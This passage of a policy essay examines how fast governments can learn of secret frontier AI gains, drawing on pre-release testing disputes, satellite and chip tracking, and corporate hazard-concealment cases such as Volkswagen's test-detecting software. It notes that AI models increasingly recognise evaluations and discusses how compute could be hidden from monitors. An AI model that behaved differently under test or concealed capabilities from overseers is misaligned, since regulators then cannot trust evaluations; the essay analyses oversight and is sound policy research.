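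A preview also comes late when a company uses a model for a long time before selling it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release. Under the present framework, officials could have waited five of those months for a preview. At an 89-day doubling time, the time horizon would roughly triple in that period. The framework would have worked better for Mythos Preview. A preview 30 days before the announcement would have fallen on 8 March, 12 days after staff gained access and three weeks before the earliest date on which there is good evidence that American officials knew about the model.

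The framework is least suited to gains in AI research ability. The classified test measures hacking, so a model that tripled the speed of a company's research could score below the threshold. The company would also have a good reason not to release the model. Officials would then have neither trigger, even though this is the gain that could start a fast takeoff.

### Which government sees a model first

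On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it suspended access for everyone. RUSI attributes the order partly to a dispute over a perceived jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The White House and Anthropic then began working on a framework for judging how severe such flaws are.

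The government was therefore able to stop a model within days of its release, using export controls rather than an AI law. It acted before it and the developer had agreed on how serious the problem was. Acting before such agreement is one way to shorten the assessment delay, but the government will sometimes be wrong. If Anthropic had followed the order literally, the foreign staff who built the models could not have helped explain the flaw, and British testers would also have lost access.

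In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had examined them, according to a Politico report cited in the Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Politico relied on two anonymous sources, one of them a senior US official. Anthropic did not give UK AISI its new Mythos 5.1 before release. This was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute confirmed in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

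By mid-October the White House had reversed its request after British lobbying, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes his warning that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

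Which government learns first therefore depends much more on Washington and the companies than on who has the best testers. A rule that American agencies test models first would shorten the delay for the United States only if those agencies could assess the models on their own, and CAISI has an eighth of the British institute's budget. The NSA has far more resources, but its results are likely to stay classified. If the British tests of Astra had waited for an American review, the American officials who now rely on published research might also have learned of the simulated attacks later.

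On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The announcement came in the week after he met the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, also has a role. Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). No published description of the force includes a power to demand a model or a test result.

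PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November, citing two former officials, that CAISI's staff have recently had to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think the change could bring CAISI more attention and money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. If the arrangement works as supporters hope, a discovery could reach the president within hours, much faster than through the Commerce Department.

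In August, members of Congress asked why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing. On 16 October, CAISI joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these cover significant actions that nobody instructed an agent to take, whether or not anyone is hurt. The state laws define incidents more narrowly. But the practices are about how companies should respond to an incident, while CISA, state regulators and foreign governments could learn from the discontinued reports what particular models could do. Some private testers now see more than those officials, since OpenAI has promised four outside groups access to its unreleased models, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

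## Outside signs of secret breakthroughs, from nuclear fission to AI

If a company keeps a model to itself and doesn't offer it for testing, a government has to rely on outside indicators. In the earlier formula, o is the time these indicators take to reveal a gain. No government is publicly known to have discovered a secret AI breakthrough this way, so the best evidence on how long it takes comes from older secrets.

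### Papers that stopped appearing

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, worried about atomic bombs before anyone had discovered that uranium atoms can split. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries should share dangerous results only with one another. His British colleagues found the idea alien to science.

In the spring of 1939, a few months after the discovery of fission, Leo Szilard tried again to persuade physicists to keep chain-reaction research secret. He came very close, according to the historian Weart in *Scientists with a secret*. A group at Columbia University held back its papers, a laboratory in Washington promised to cooperate, and leading British physicists agreed to help. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, partly because they feared losing credit to rivals and partly because a news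 service had already publicised American work that sounded like theirs. On 22 April they published an estimate in *Nature* of how many neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going. Scientists in Britain and Germany promptly wrote to their governments about uranium, so those governments got their first sign from an openly published paper.

American physicists stopped publishing on fission in 1940. In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on uranium before printing them, and within weeks his committee was censoring the whole field without government help. The censorship worked. Enrico Fermi's group had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for building a reactor, and kept the measurement secret. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned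 instead to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of.

But outsiders could notice that publication had stopped. Scientific Russia's popular account *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* describes how Georgy Flyorov, a Red Army lieutenant, noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear topics had vanished from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were building a bomb in secret, and wrote to Stalin. Stalin started a small nuclear weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943. According to the Wilson Center's *Pervukhin, Mikhail*, he was responding to spies' reports on the Anglo-American project as well as to his own scientists, so it is hard to say how much the missing papers alone mattered.

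Flyorov noticed the gap in published papers about two years after Breit's committee began its work. He was unusually well placed to notice it, because he had helped discover a new kind of fission in 1940 and knew which papers to expect. Even to him the evidence was ambiguous, since many physicists had left their usual research for other war work, such as radar.

### Dust from the first Soviet bomb

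Flyorov was present when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, according to the Nuclear Museum. American analysts had thought mid-1953 the most probable date for a first Soviet test, and mid-1950 possible. On 3 September an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filters to trap radioactive particles, and technicians found traces on them. Burr (2009), editor of a collection of declassified records on the case, notes that this was the detection network's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111.

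Burr writes in a later article that on 9 September the director of the CIA told President Truman about abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific and gave an atomic explosion in Asia as his first hypothesis. Meanwhile, American and British planes collected more air samples, the US Navy checked rainwater, and chemists analysed the debris. By 19 September the Air Force's specialists had concluded that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb between 27 and 30 August. Truman announced the test four days later.

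Detecting the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, took 5 days, and the assessment took about 16. The first alert was ambiguous, but the follow-up produced samples within days that could settle the question. The Americans were also lucky, because their detection network had been operating routinely only since that spring. The dust showed that the Soviets already had a working bomb, more than six years after Stalin had started the programme.

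### Seventeen years of hidden germ weapons

In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the treaty that bans biological weapons. At about the same time, it began a large new programme to build them with genetic engineering, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Much of the research took place in a network of institutes called Biopreparat, which claimed to do civilian work.

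A physical sign appeared in 1979, when anthrax killed people in Sverdlovsk, just downwind of a military laboratory. The CIA blamed weapons research, but Soviet officials blamed natural causes such as tainted meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. Proof came only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in October 1989. The programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

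Even then, the Soviet government did not admit it. As Hoffman recounts in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010), the British and American ambassadors protested in May 1990, but in August the Soviet foreign minister's talking points for a meeting with his American counterpart still included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

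| Secret | What outsiders noticed | Time before they noticed | Time before they were confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fission research, censored from mid-1940 | Missing papers | About 2 years | Unclear; spies also reported on it |
| Soviet atomic test, August 1949 | Radioactive dust | 5 days | About 3 weeks |
| Soviet biological weapons, from about 1972 | Anthrax deaths | About 7 years | About 17 years, through a defector |

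Physical traces revealed secret activity fastest when it unavoidably left them and someone was already collecting them. People supplied much more detail, but the West had to wait for a well-informed insider to leave. Zilinskas points out that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how the top-level decisions had been made. In the 1940s, Germany learned about an earlier Soviet germ programme by questioning prisoners of war, and some of what they said was wrong.

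These cases probably make detection look easier than it is. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that the international monitoring system for nuclear tests detected all six of North Korea's known tests, but notes that the public would not know about nuclear weapons work a state had kept secret well enough.

### Data centres from above

Heat is AI's closest equivalent to radioactive dust. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and could fit into a building of 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers would look out of place there,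 because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings up to about nine times that size have a cooling tower.

Smaller sites are harder to tell apart from other buildings. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100-equivalents would fit in a 12-metre container. One researcher's image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

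The nonprofit research institute Epoch AI tracks the largest AI data centers through satellite images and permits. Construction takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), so a government can see new capacity coming long before anyone trains a model on it. This method could miss a secret site, because Epoch finds sites partly through company announcements, news and social media (Epoch AI, *Methodology*), all of which a company hiding a site would avoid.

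Satellite images also reveal much more about a site's size than about its use. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of power for computing and chips equivalent to 199,000 H100s, but it labels Google DeepMind's use of the site "speculative". An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of that speed, the site could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, in about two weeks. Satellite images would look the same if Google spent those two weeks answering customers' questions.

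Electricity records might help a little. Use of AI products varies over the day, while a training run continues through the night, so a site whose power use stopped following a daily cycle might have switched to training. But a company can keep its power use flat all the time by filling quiet hours with research jobs. Officials looking for an unknown site would also have to rule out smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, which draw steady power too.

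### Chip purchases and hidden projects

Chips are easier to trace than buildings because so few companies make them. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and a single company, TSMC, does almost all advanced chip manufacturing. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment may hold records that reveal hidden sites.

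A large chip order suggests how much computing power a company will have some months later, but the buyer may rent the chips to somebody else. Conversely, a company that buys no new chips may have found a way to do more with the ones it has.

Published estimates of how hard it would be to hide an AI project are mostly optimistic about detection:

- The AI Futures Project has proposed a US–China agreement called Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports its estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips.
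- Rodriguez and Cox summarise the proposal as relying on the fact that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare.
- MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* judges it highly unlikely that anyone could secretly train a model across many scattered sites during a pause. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advocates such a pause, so it has some interest in showing that one could be enforced.
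- Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious. They think around a million chips may be untraceable, and they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

These estimates are closer than they look. If officials found 98.5 per cent of today's 20.2 million chips, they would still miss about 300,000. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^26 operations in a month, and one with 10,000 would need nearly ten months. In a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one reply put the median estimate of a secret project's computing power at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection.

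The estimates also concern governments that cheat on a treaty by hiding chips from inspectors. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Google have no need to hide their data centres, which are lawful and often announced in press releases. A search for hidden chips would not reveal a secret model at a publicly known site.

### People, papers, products and money

So few researchers can advance the frontier that a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret project without anybody noticing, according to *The Closing Window*. Such recruitment could reveal a new project within weeks, but it would reveal little about an established developer, which already employs such people. That developer might hire fewer researchers if AI took over much of the research, but companies also cut hiring when they run short of money. Departures are also ambiguous, since an employee may leave because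 of an alarming discovery or for a better salary. Watching researchers closely would also intrude on their privacy, one of the drawbacks that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers in ranking 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research.

A lack of publications would be a weak sign of a secret breakthrough today, because AI developers already publish little. Flyorov could notice missing papers only because physicists had been publishing them. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training method.

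Even when a team publishes steadily, outsiders need months to tell whether it has stopped. Suppose a team publishes two papers a month on average, at random times. The chance of two months without a paper is e^(−4), or about 2 per cent, so an office watching 50 such teams would see roughly one such gap every two months by luck. A four-month gap would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 times. But if papers take three months to appear, those already submitted would hide the change at first, and the office would become confident about seven months after the team stopped submitting. If time horizons doubled every 89 days, they would have grown about fivefold by then.

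A sudden jump in a company's products or research output is stronger evidence. When OpenAI announced in May that an internal model had disproved one of Erdős's conjectures, outsiders learned that the company had something better than its products. But the company chose what to announce and when, so a government relying on such announcements would learn only about the gains the company wished to advertise. A jump in a released product appears even later, after months of internal use, and may come from letting an old model compute for longer. A large price cut could mean that a company has found a more efficient algorithm, or that it is selling at a loss to win customers. A company that did find a more efficient algorithm might also keep its prices up and pocket the savings.

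Revenue mainly reflects models that are already on sale, and it arrives with the quarterly accounts. In principle, an analyst could use it to estimate how many chips a company needs for its customers and infer that the rest are used for research, but the errors would be too large for the result to be useful. Suppose, as an invented example, that outside estimates put a company's stock at 1 million H100-equivalents and the number serving customers at 600,000, each with a 30 per cent error. The remainder would be 400,000, give or take 350,000, and the company could move 100,000 chips from customers to automated research without noticeably changing that estimate. An error of 30 per cent is a fair guess for figures that companies keep secret.

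Leaks can be faster and much more specific than any of these. Fortune reported on Anthropic's draft announcement of Mythos Preview 30 days after the company's staff got wide access to the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that whistleblower programmes could work even if a project used only small clusters, which satellites would miss. But leaks depend on accidents or on people willing to take risks with only partial legal protection, and they can be wrong. In March 1939 a news service mistakenly reported that American researchers had already made the French team's discovery, and the report helped turn Joliot against secrecy.

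Outsiders can also reach a correct conclusion from evidence that may not support it. Early in 1939 a secretary at Columbia opened a telegram by mistake, and Szilard learned that it described Joliot's experiments as secret. He correctly inferred that Joliot was working on fission. But Weart found that Joliot had not yet started this work when the telegram's recipient visited Paris, and it is unclear which experiments the telegram referred to.

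### Gains that need no new buildings

Building an atomic bomb required factories and uranium, and eventually produced an explosion. Training a much larger AI model than before also requires construction, chips and power, and outsiders can see at least some of this in advance. But a developer can also make a large gain by finding a better algorithm and running it on computers it already has.

RAND, a research organisation, cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a single discovery that cut the requirement tenfold would equal about 27 months of ordinary progress. It need not change the developer's electricity bill, and it might fit into a few pages of code, much as Fermi's crucial result about carbon was a single measurement.

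| How the gain arises | Physical trace | Other possible signs |
|---|---|---|
| A larger training run at a new site | Construction, usually one to three years ahead | Permits, chip orders, suppliers' records |
| A larger training run at an existing site | At most, a change in the pattern of power use | Slower service for customers |
| A better algorithm on the same chips | None | Leaks, price cuts, fewer papers |
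| Better software around an existing model | None | Outside users may find the same improvement |
| AI taking over more of the research | None, if the company moves chips from customers to research | Changes in hiring, leaks, sudden results |

Algorithmic gains leave some outside signs. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, although a frontier developer runs so many experiments that a promising one would not stand out. Employees also take ideas with them when they change companies. If a company trains a bigger model with a new method, outsiders may see the model's size, but they will underestimate the result because they assume the old efficiency. For example, after a tenfold algorithmic gain, an analyst who worked from the chip count alone would estimate a training run at 10^26 operations, when matching its result with the old method would take 10^27.

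Progress in algorithms also shrinks the projects that satellites have to find. If the computing power needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, the hidden 10,000-chip site that needs nearly ten months to train it today would need just over three months if it started a year from now.

This matters most for a fast takeoff. Davidson and Houlden's scenario assumes a fixed number of chips, so it would need no construction. *The Closing Window* adds that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a model that can do AI research might drive rapid progress simply by running. The equivalent of the 1949 explosion would be something the model did in the outside world. Hugging Face's staff spotted an intruder within days, but outsiders would have nothing to spot if a company used its model only to write better training code.

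### Signs that officials overlooked

Better indicators may not help much, because governments have missed signs that they already had. Before the Soviet test, the CIA's agents had obtained details of calcium production in the Soviet zone of Germany. Calcium was essential for separating uranium metal from its ore, but the CIA's analysts failed to take this production into account. On 20 September 1949, when Air Force specialists had already identified the bomb, the analysts issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The CIA's director later told Congress that his agency had been wrong by only a few months, which was true only of the earliest date it had considered possible. In the Sverdlovsk case, Western governments had the physical sign for ten years before they had proof.

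According to Burr, the analysts erred partly because nuclear intelligence had become a marginal part of their work. Staff who expected the bomb in 1953 had little reason to read a report about calcium closely. But the weather plane carried filters on its routine flights regardless of what the analysts expected. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, and other officials had pushed for a detection system because they feared an "atomic Pearl Harbor". Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, had made the Air Force responsible for it in 1947.

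The same approach could work for AI. An office could record a fixed list of signs every month, including new sites, large chip orders, gaps in publications and unexplained research results, and decide beforehand which combination would lead it to question a company. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check because permits and company publications are not reliable enough on their own.

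Each sign is weak evidence on its own, so combinations matter. Suppose, for illustration, that one company in 100 has a large secret gain in a given quarter, and that a particular sign appears in 80 per cent of such cases and 10 per cent of the others. When the sign appears, the chance of a secret gain is only about 7 per cent. With two independent signs of this strength it is about 39 per cent, and with three about 84 per cent. But real signs are often related. A company about to launch an ordinary product might go quiet, buy chips and hire people at the same time, so the three signs together could be little stronger evidence than one.

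Even a 7 per cent chance justifies a phone call, so a sign could give a regulator reason to start asking questions. The company might deny everything, as the Soviet foreign ministry did when presented with Pasechnik's evidence. If officials had the power to inspect, the sign would then give them a place to start, but otherwise they would have to wait for another one.

Another risk is that rival governments can see most outside signs and act on them too. Flyorov's inference helped persuade Stalin to start a bomb programme. After Truman announced the Soviet test, American officials called for a huge increase in military spending, a reaction Stalin had hoped to avoid by keeping the bomb secret. A government that noticed signs of a breakthrough at an American AI company might speed up its own country's research, whether or not the breakthrough was real.

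## How late regulators learned of hazards in other industries

American law has for decades required makers of cars, chemicals, aircraft and nuclear power to report hazards to regulators, but companies have still kept such knowledge to themselves for years. In the five cases below, the delays ranged from about two years to almost twenty.

| Case | What the company knew, and when | Its duty | When the regulator understood | What brought it out |
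|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors (GM) ignition switch | Weak switch before 2002; link to airbag failures by spring 2012 | Report within 5 working days of determining that a safety defect exists | February 2014 | An expert working for a victim's lawyer, then GM's own report |
| DuPont and PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon | June 1981: the chemical passes from mother to fetus | Report immediately | March 2001 | A lawyer suing DuPont |
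| Volkswagen diesel software | 2006: engineers plan to cheat emissions tests | Certify truthfully that cars meet the limits | September 2015 | Road tests by university researchers |
| Boeing's MCAS flight software | November 2016: it works at lower speeds than a key group of officials had heard | Describe it fully to the officials who set pilot training | After a crash in October 2018 | The crash |
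| Davis-Besse nuclear reactor, Ohio | 2000: rust-coloured deposits on the reactor's lid | Give complete and accurate information | March 2002 | Repair work |

### Deadlines that wait for a decision

GM's ignition switch turned so easily that a driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock the key out of the "run" position, which stopped the engine and disabled the airbags. Carmakers must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days after a defect "has been determined to be safety related", according to NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015). Either the company or the agency can make that determination, but the company usually has the facts first.

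GM took more than a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) and *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (Valukas, 2014) give most of the dates. GM had hired Anton Valukas, a lawyer, to find out what went wrong.

- **Before production began in 2002**, tests showed that the switch fell below GM's own specification. The engineer in charge approved it anyway.
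- **In 2004 and 2005**, engineers looked into cars that stalled on the road and decided that safety was not at stake. They did not know that the airbags would fail with the key in the wrong position. GM rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.
- **In 2006**, the same engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number. For years afterwards, investigators could not explain why newer cars had fewer failures.
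- **By spring 2012**, investigators, supervisors and lawyers at GM knew that the switch could stop airbags from working.
- **In 2013**, an expert working for a victim's lawyer took old and new switches apart and found the difference. GM needed another 10 months to recall the cars.
- **On 17 December 2013**, the responsible GM executives met and did not agree to report the defect. They met again on 31 January 2014 and agreed.
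- **On 7 February 2014**, GM told NHTSA.

GM reported the defect on 7 February, the fifth working day after its formal decision on 31 January, so by that count it was on time. Prosecutors counted from spring 2012 instead, which made the report about 20 months late, and GM forfeited $900 million. A company therefore can't rely on a late formal decision to protect it in court, but the dispute over the starting date took place only after the recall. A developer could also argue under New York's AI law that the clock starts at its formal decision.

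A deadline of this kind also gives a company a reason not to record that it has found anything. In *GM Consent Order Press Conference* (2014), David Friedman, then acting head of NHTSA, described training materials that discouraged GM's staff from using words such as "defect" and "dangerous". He thought this had made it harder for engineers to warn their managers.

The car rule requires a company to give a chronology of the main events behind its determination, including when it received each warning. This requirement would be worth copying for AI, because a regulator could use the chronology to work out how long the company took to recognize the hazard and how long it then waited to report it. The first incident report under the state AI laws doesn't have to include a chronology.

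DuPont's legal deadline was much stricter. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must "immediately inform" the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), without waiting for a committee's decision, once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. DuPont nonetheless held its 1981 finding for 7,204 days, from 15 June 1981 to 6 March 2001, according to *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure* (Nakayama, 2005).

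In 1981 DuPont moved female employees at its plant away from PFOA and told them to see a doctor before getting pregnant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Says DuPont Withheld Chemical's Danger*. The company found the chemical in public water supplies in the mid-1980s, according to EPA's announcement of its complaint (EPA 2004). By 1987 it knew that PFOA levels in tap water near the plant exceeded its own safety guideline.

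In May 1997, EPA used the plant's waste permit to request the "known toxicological information" on PFOA. DuPont answered a month later but left out the 1981 data. EPA had no reason to think anything was missing until Robert Bilott, a lawyer for local residents, sent it documents he had obtained through his lawsuit. EPA's power to demand information was of little use because the agency could not tell whether the answer was complete.

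The penalty was small given the length of the delay. EPA calculated a theoretical maximum of $183.8 million for the 1981 data alone, but it doubted that it could win that much. A judge might have cut the figure to $6.1 million by applying a lower rate, or to $16.6 million by counting only the last five years. DuPont was also ready to argue that the human data only confirmed the animal findings it had already reported. The two sides settled all eight alleged violations for $10.25 million in penalties and $6.25 million in environmental projects. DuPont admitted no liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*.

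EPA had also weakened its own case. In the 1990s it ran a programme that let chemical companies settle past failures to report. Over five years it issued so many notices, waivers and amendments that a judge could not work out what DuPont still had to disclose about polluted water. An amnesty can bring out old information, but an AI regulator that offered one would have to say clearly which duties continued in the meantime.

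### Tests and data that the company controls

Volkswagen's engineers could not design a diesel engine that met American limits on nitrogen oxides and also appealed to buyers, so they wrote software that recognised the official laboratory test. The software detected the pattern of speeds that regulators had published for the test and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how the engineers improved the deception in 2014 by adding a check on the angle of the steering wheel, since a car on a test stand doesn't need to steer. They put the check into existing cars through an update that Volkswagen presented as an improvement.

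Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions from Volkswagen's diesel cars by testing them on the road, in a study commissioned by a nonprofit group and released in March 2014. Regulators then spent about 18 months asking Volkswagen for an explanation. The company's employees blamed innocent mechanical faults until September 2015, when Volkswagen admitted to using software to cheat emissions tests, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. By then the agencies had made clear that they would not certify its next diesel models without a proper answer. Withholding approval for sale gives a regulator no leverage over an AI model that its developer never plans to sell.

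Two features of the case apply well to AI. First, a product that can recognise a test can defeat an official evaluation for years, and AI models are getting better at recognising tests, even if nobody designed them to. Second, the regulators knew of a specific, published anomaly for a year and a half before they understood it, because the only people who could explain it were lying to them.

NHTSA also depends heavily on what companies send it. After a scandal over faulty tyres, Congress passed a law in 2000 to give the agency earlier warning, and NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) put it into effect. Carmakers now file quarterly counts of complaints and warranty claims, along with every claim of death or injury. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and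 Investigate Vehicle* (2015) found serious problems with this system:

- Companies sort incidents into 24 categories, although a car may have more than 15,000 components. GM filed two similar reports of the switch failing under "engine and engine cooling" and "electrical".
- Some companies avoided the word "fire" by writing phrases such as "strange odor".
- NHTSA could inspect companies' records but had never done so. The head of its defects office said that it relied on the "honor system".
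- One carmaker left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. NHTSA staff had asked it about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company owned up in October 2014.
- A maker of recreational vehicles failed to file the required data for about ten years after NHTSA first noticed.

AI developers can also choose their own wording in the quarterly summaries they send to California. Analysts at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told auditors that they seldom used the quarterly data they received because it was out of date by the time it reached them.

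Boeing did not tell one part of its regulator about a change to software on the 737 MAX. The software, MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials who set pilot training that MCAS would operate only in unusual, high-speed manoeuvres, but it later extended the software to low speeds. In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot noticed this in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. The training officials learned of the change only after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The manuals and training requirements had left MCAS out.

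In 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for 737 MAX pilot training about MCAS, the plane's flight-control software. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot the next year. The Transportation Department's inspector general had reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew MCAS had been extended to low speeds, while key certification engineers and the training officials did not. Information was similarly uneven within the US government when some agencies were testing Claude Mythos Preview and CISA could not get access to it.

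### Officials who had the evidence in front of them

In February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper investigated a fatal crash of GM's Chevrolet Cobalt in which the airbags had not opened. He noted that the key had probably been in the accessory position, found five complaints about the same problem on NHTSA's website, and wrote that the key's position had probably prevented the airbags from deploying. GM passed his report to NHTSA in June 2007. According to prosecutors, GM itself did not understand the danger until almost five years later.

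Two NHTSA employees read the file, and neither noted the trooper's explanation. One of them saw that the car's data recorder showed the key in the wrong position, but he blamed the airbag failure on the long delay between the first and last impacts. That November, staff proposed an investigation into the airbags. The agency declined and did not document why. A senior official asked for more information, but the employee watching the issue left in 2008 and nobody took it over. In 2011 the agency's analysis of 22 vehicles with possible airbag problems ranked the Cobalt second for injuries and fourth for deaths.

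In the terms of the earlier formula, the information reached the agency by the outside route in 2007, and the assessment delay was 6 years and 8 months. A faster report from GM would have helped only if it had been clear enough to make up for what the agency lacked. The agency had 13 people to look for possible defects in every vehicle on American roads. In 2014, one of them did the first screening of nearly 78,000 complaints, or about 330 a day, in roughly half of his working time. If half a day is four hours, he had about 44 seconds for each complaint, and he set aside about 90 per cent of them.

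NHTSA was short of expertise as well as time. Three employees who screened airbag incidents had no training in airbags, and officials told the auditors that in 2007 they had been unsure under what conditions the airbags were supposed to open. NHTSA later wrote a training plan, but a follow-up audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the agency had not carried it out.

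The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has posted resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s. They have offices on site, can enter most areas without notice and can read the plant's internal records. No frontier AI developer has a government inspector with that kind of access.

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant also had resident inspectors. Water containing boric acid had been leaking through a crack in the lid of the reactor vessel and corroding the steel, probably for at least four years. In March 2002, workers repairing the lid found a hole about 15 centimetres deep. Only a stainless steel lining roughly a centimetre thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water.

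The lid sits under insulation inside the containment building, and people can examine it closely only when the reactor is shut down, about every two years. But staff had photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid during the 2000 shutdown, and filters elsewhere in the building kept clogging with rust particles. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leakage and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or passed on everything they knew. The NRC also regarded the plant's owner as a good performer, so it inspected less and asked fewer questions.

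The owner misled the NRC as well. In late 2001, NRC staff worried about cracks at plants of the same type and prepared an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year. They let the plant run until February 2002 after the company gave assurances about its past inspections. The company later admitted that employees had made false statements and agreed to pay $28 million.

Standing access did not ensure that anyone saw the problem at Davis-Besse. It probably helps in general, because on-site inspectors find many smaller faults that get little public attention. An evaluator inside an AI company would also find it hard to know which odd details matter, and would have far less experience to draw on than the nuclear industry had after four decades of running reactors.

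### How much misconduct ever comes out

These cases all eventually became public. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, estimates that only about a third of frauds at large listed companies do. The estimate draws on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after which its clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny from investors, journalists and regulators. If those companies were about as dishonest as others, the extra fraud discovered among them shows how much normally stays hidden.

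Even that may be too high, because the calculation assumes the extra scrutiny exposed everything, which it surely did not. But Andersen's clients may have been more dishonest than average, which would make hidden fraud look more common than it is. Tests for this found little sign that they were.

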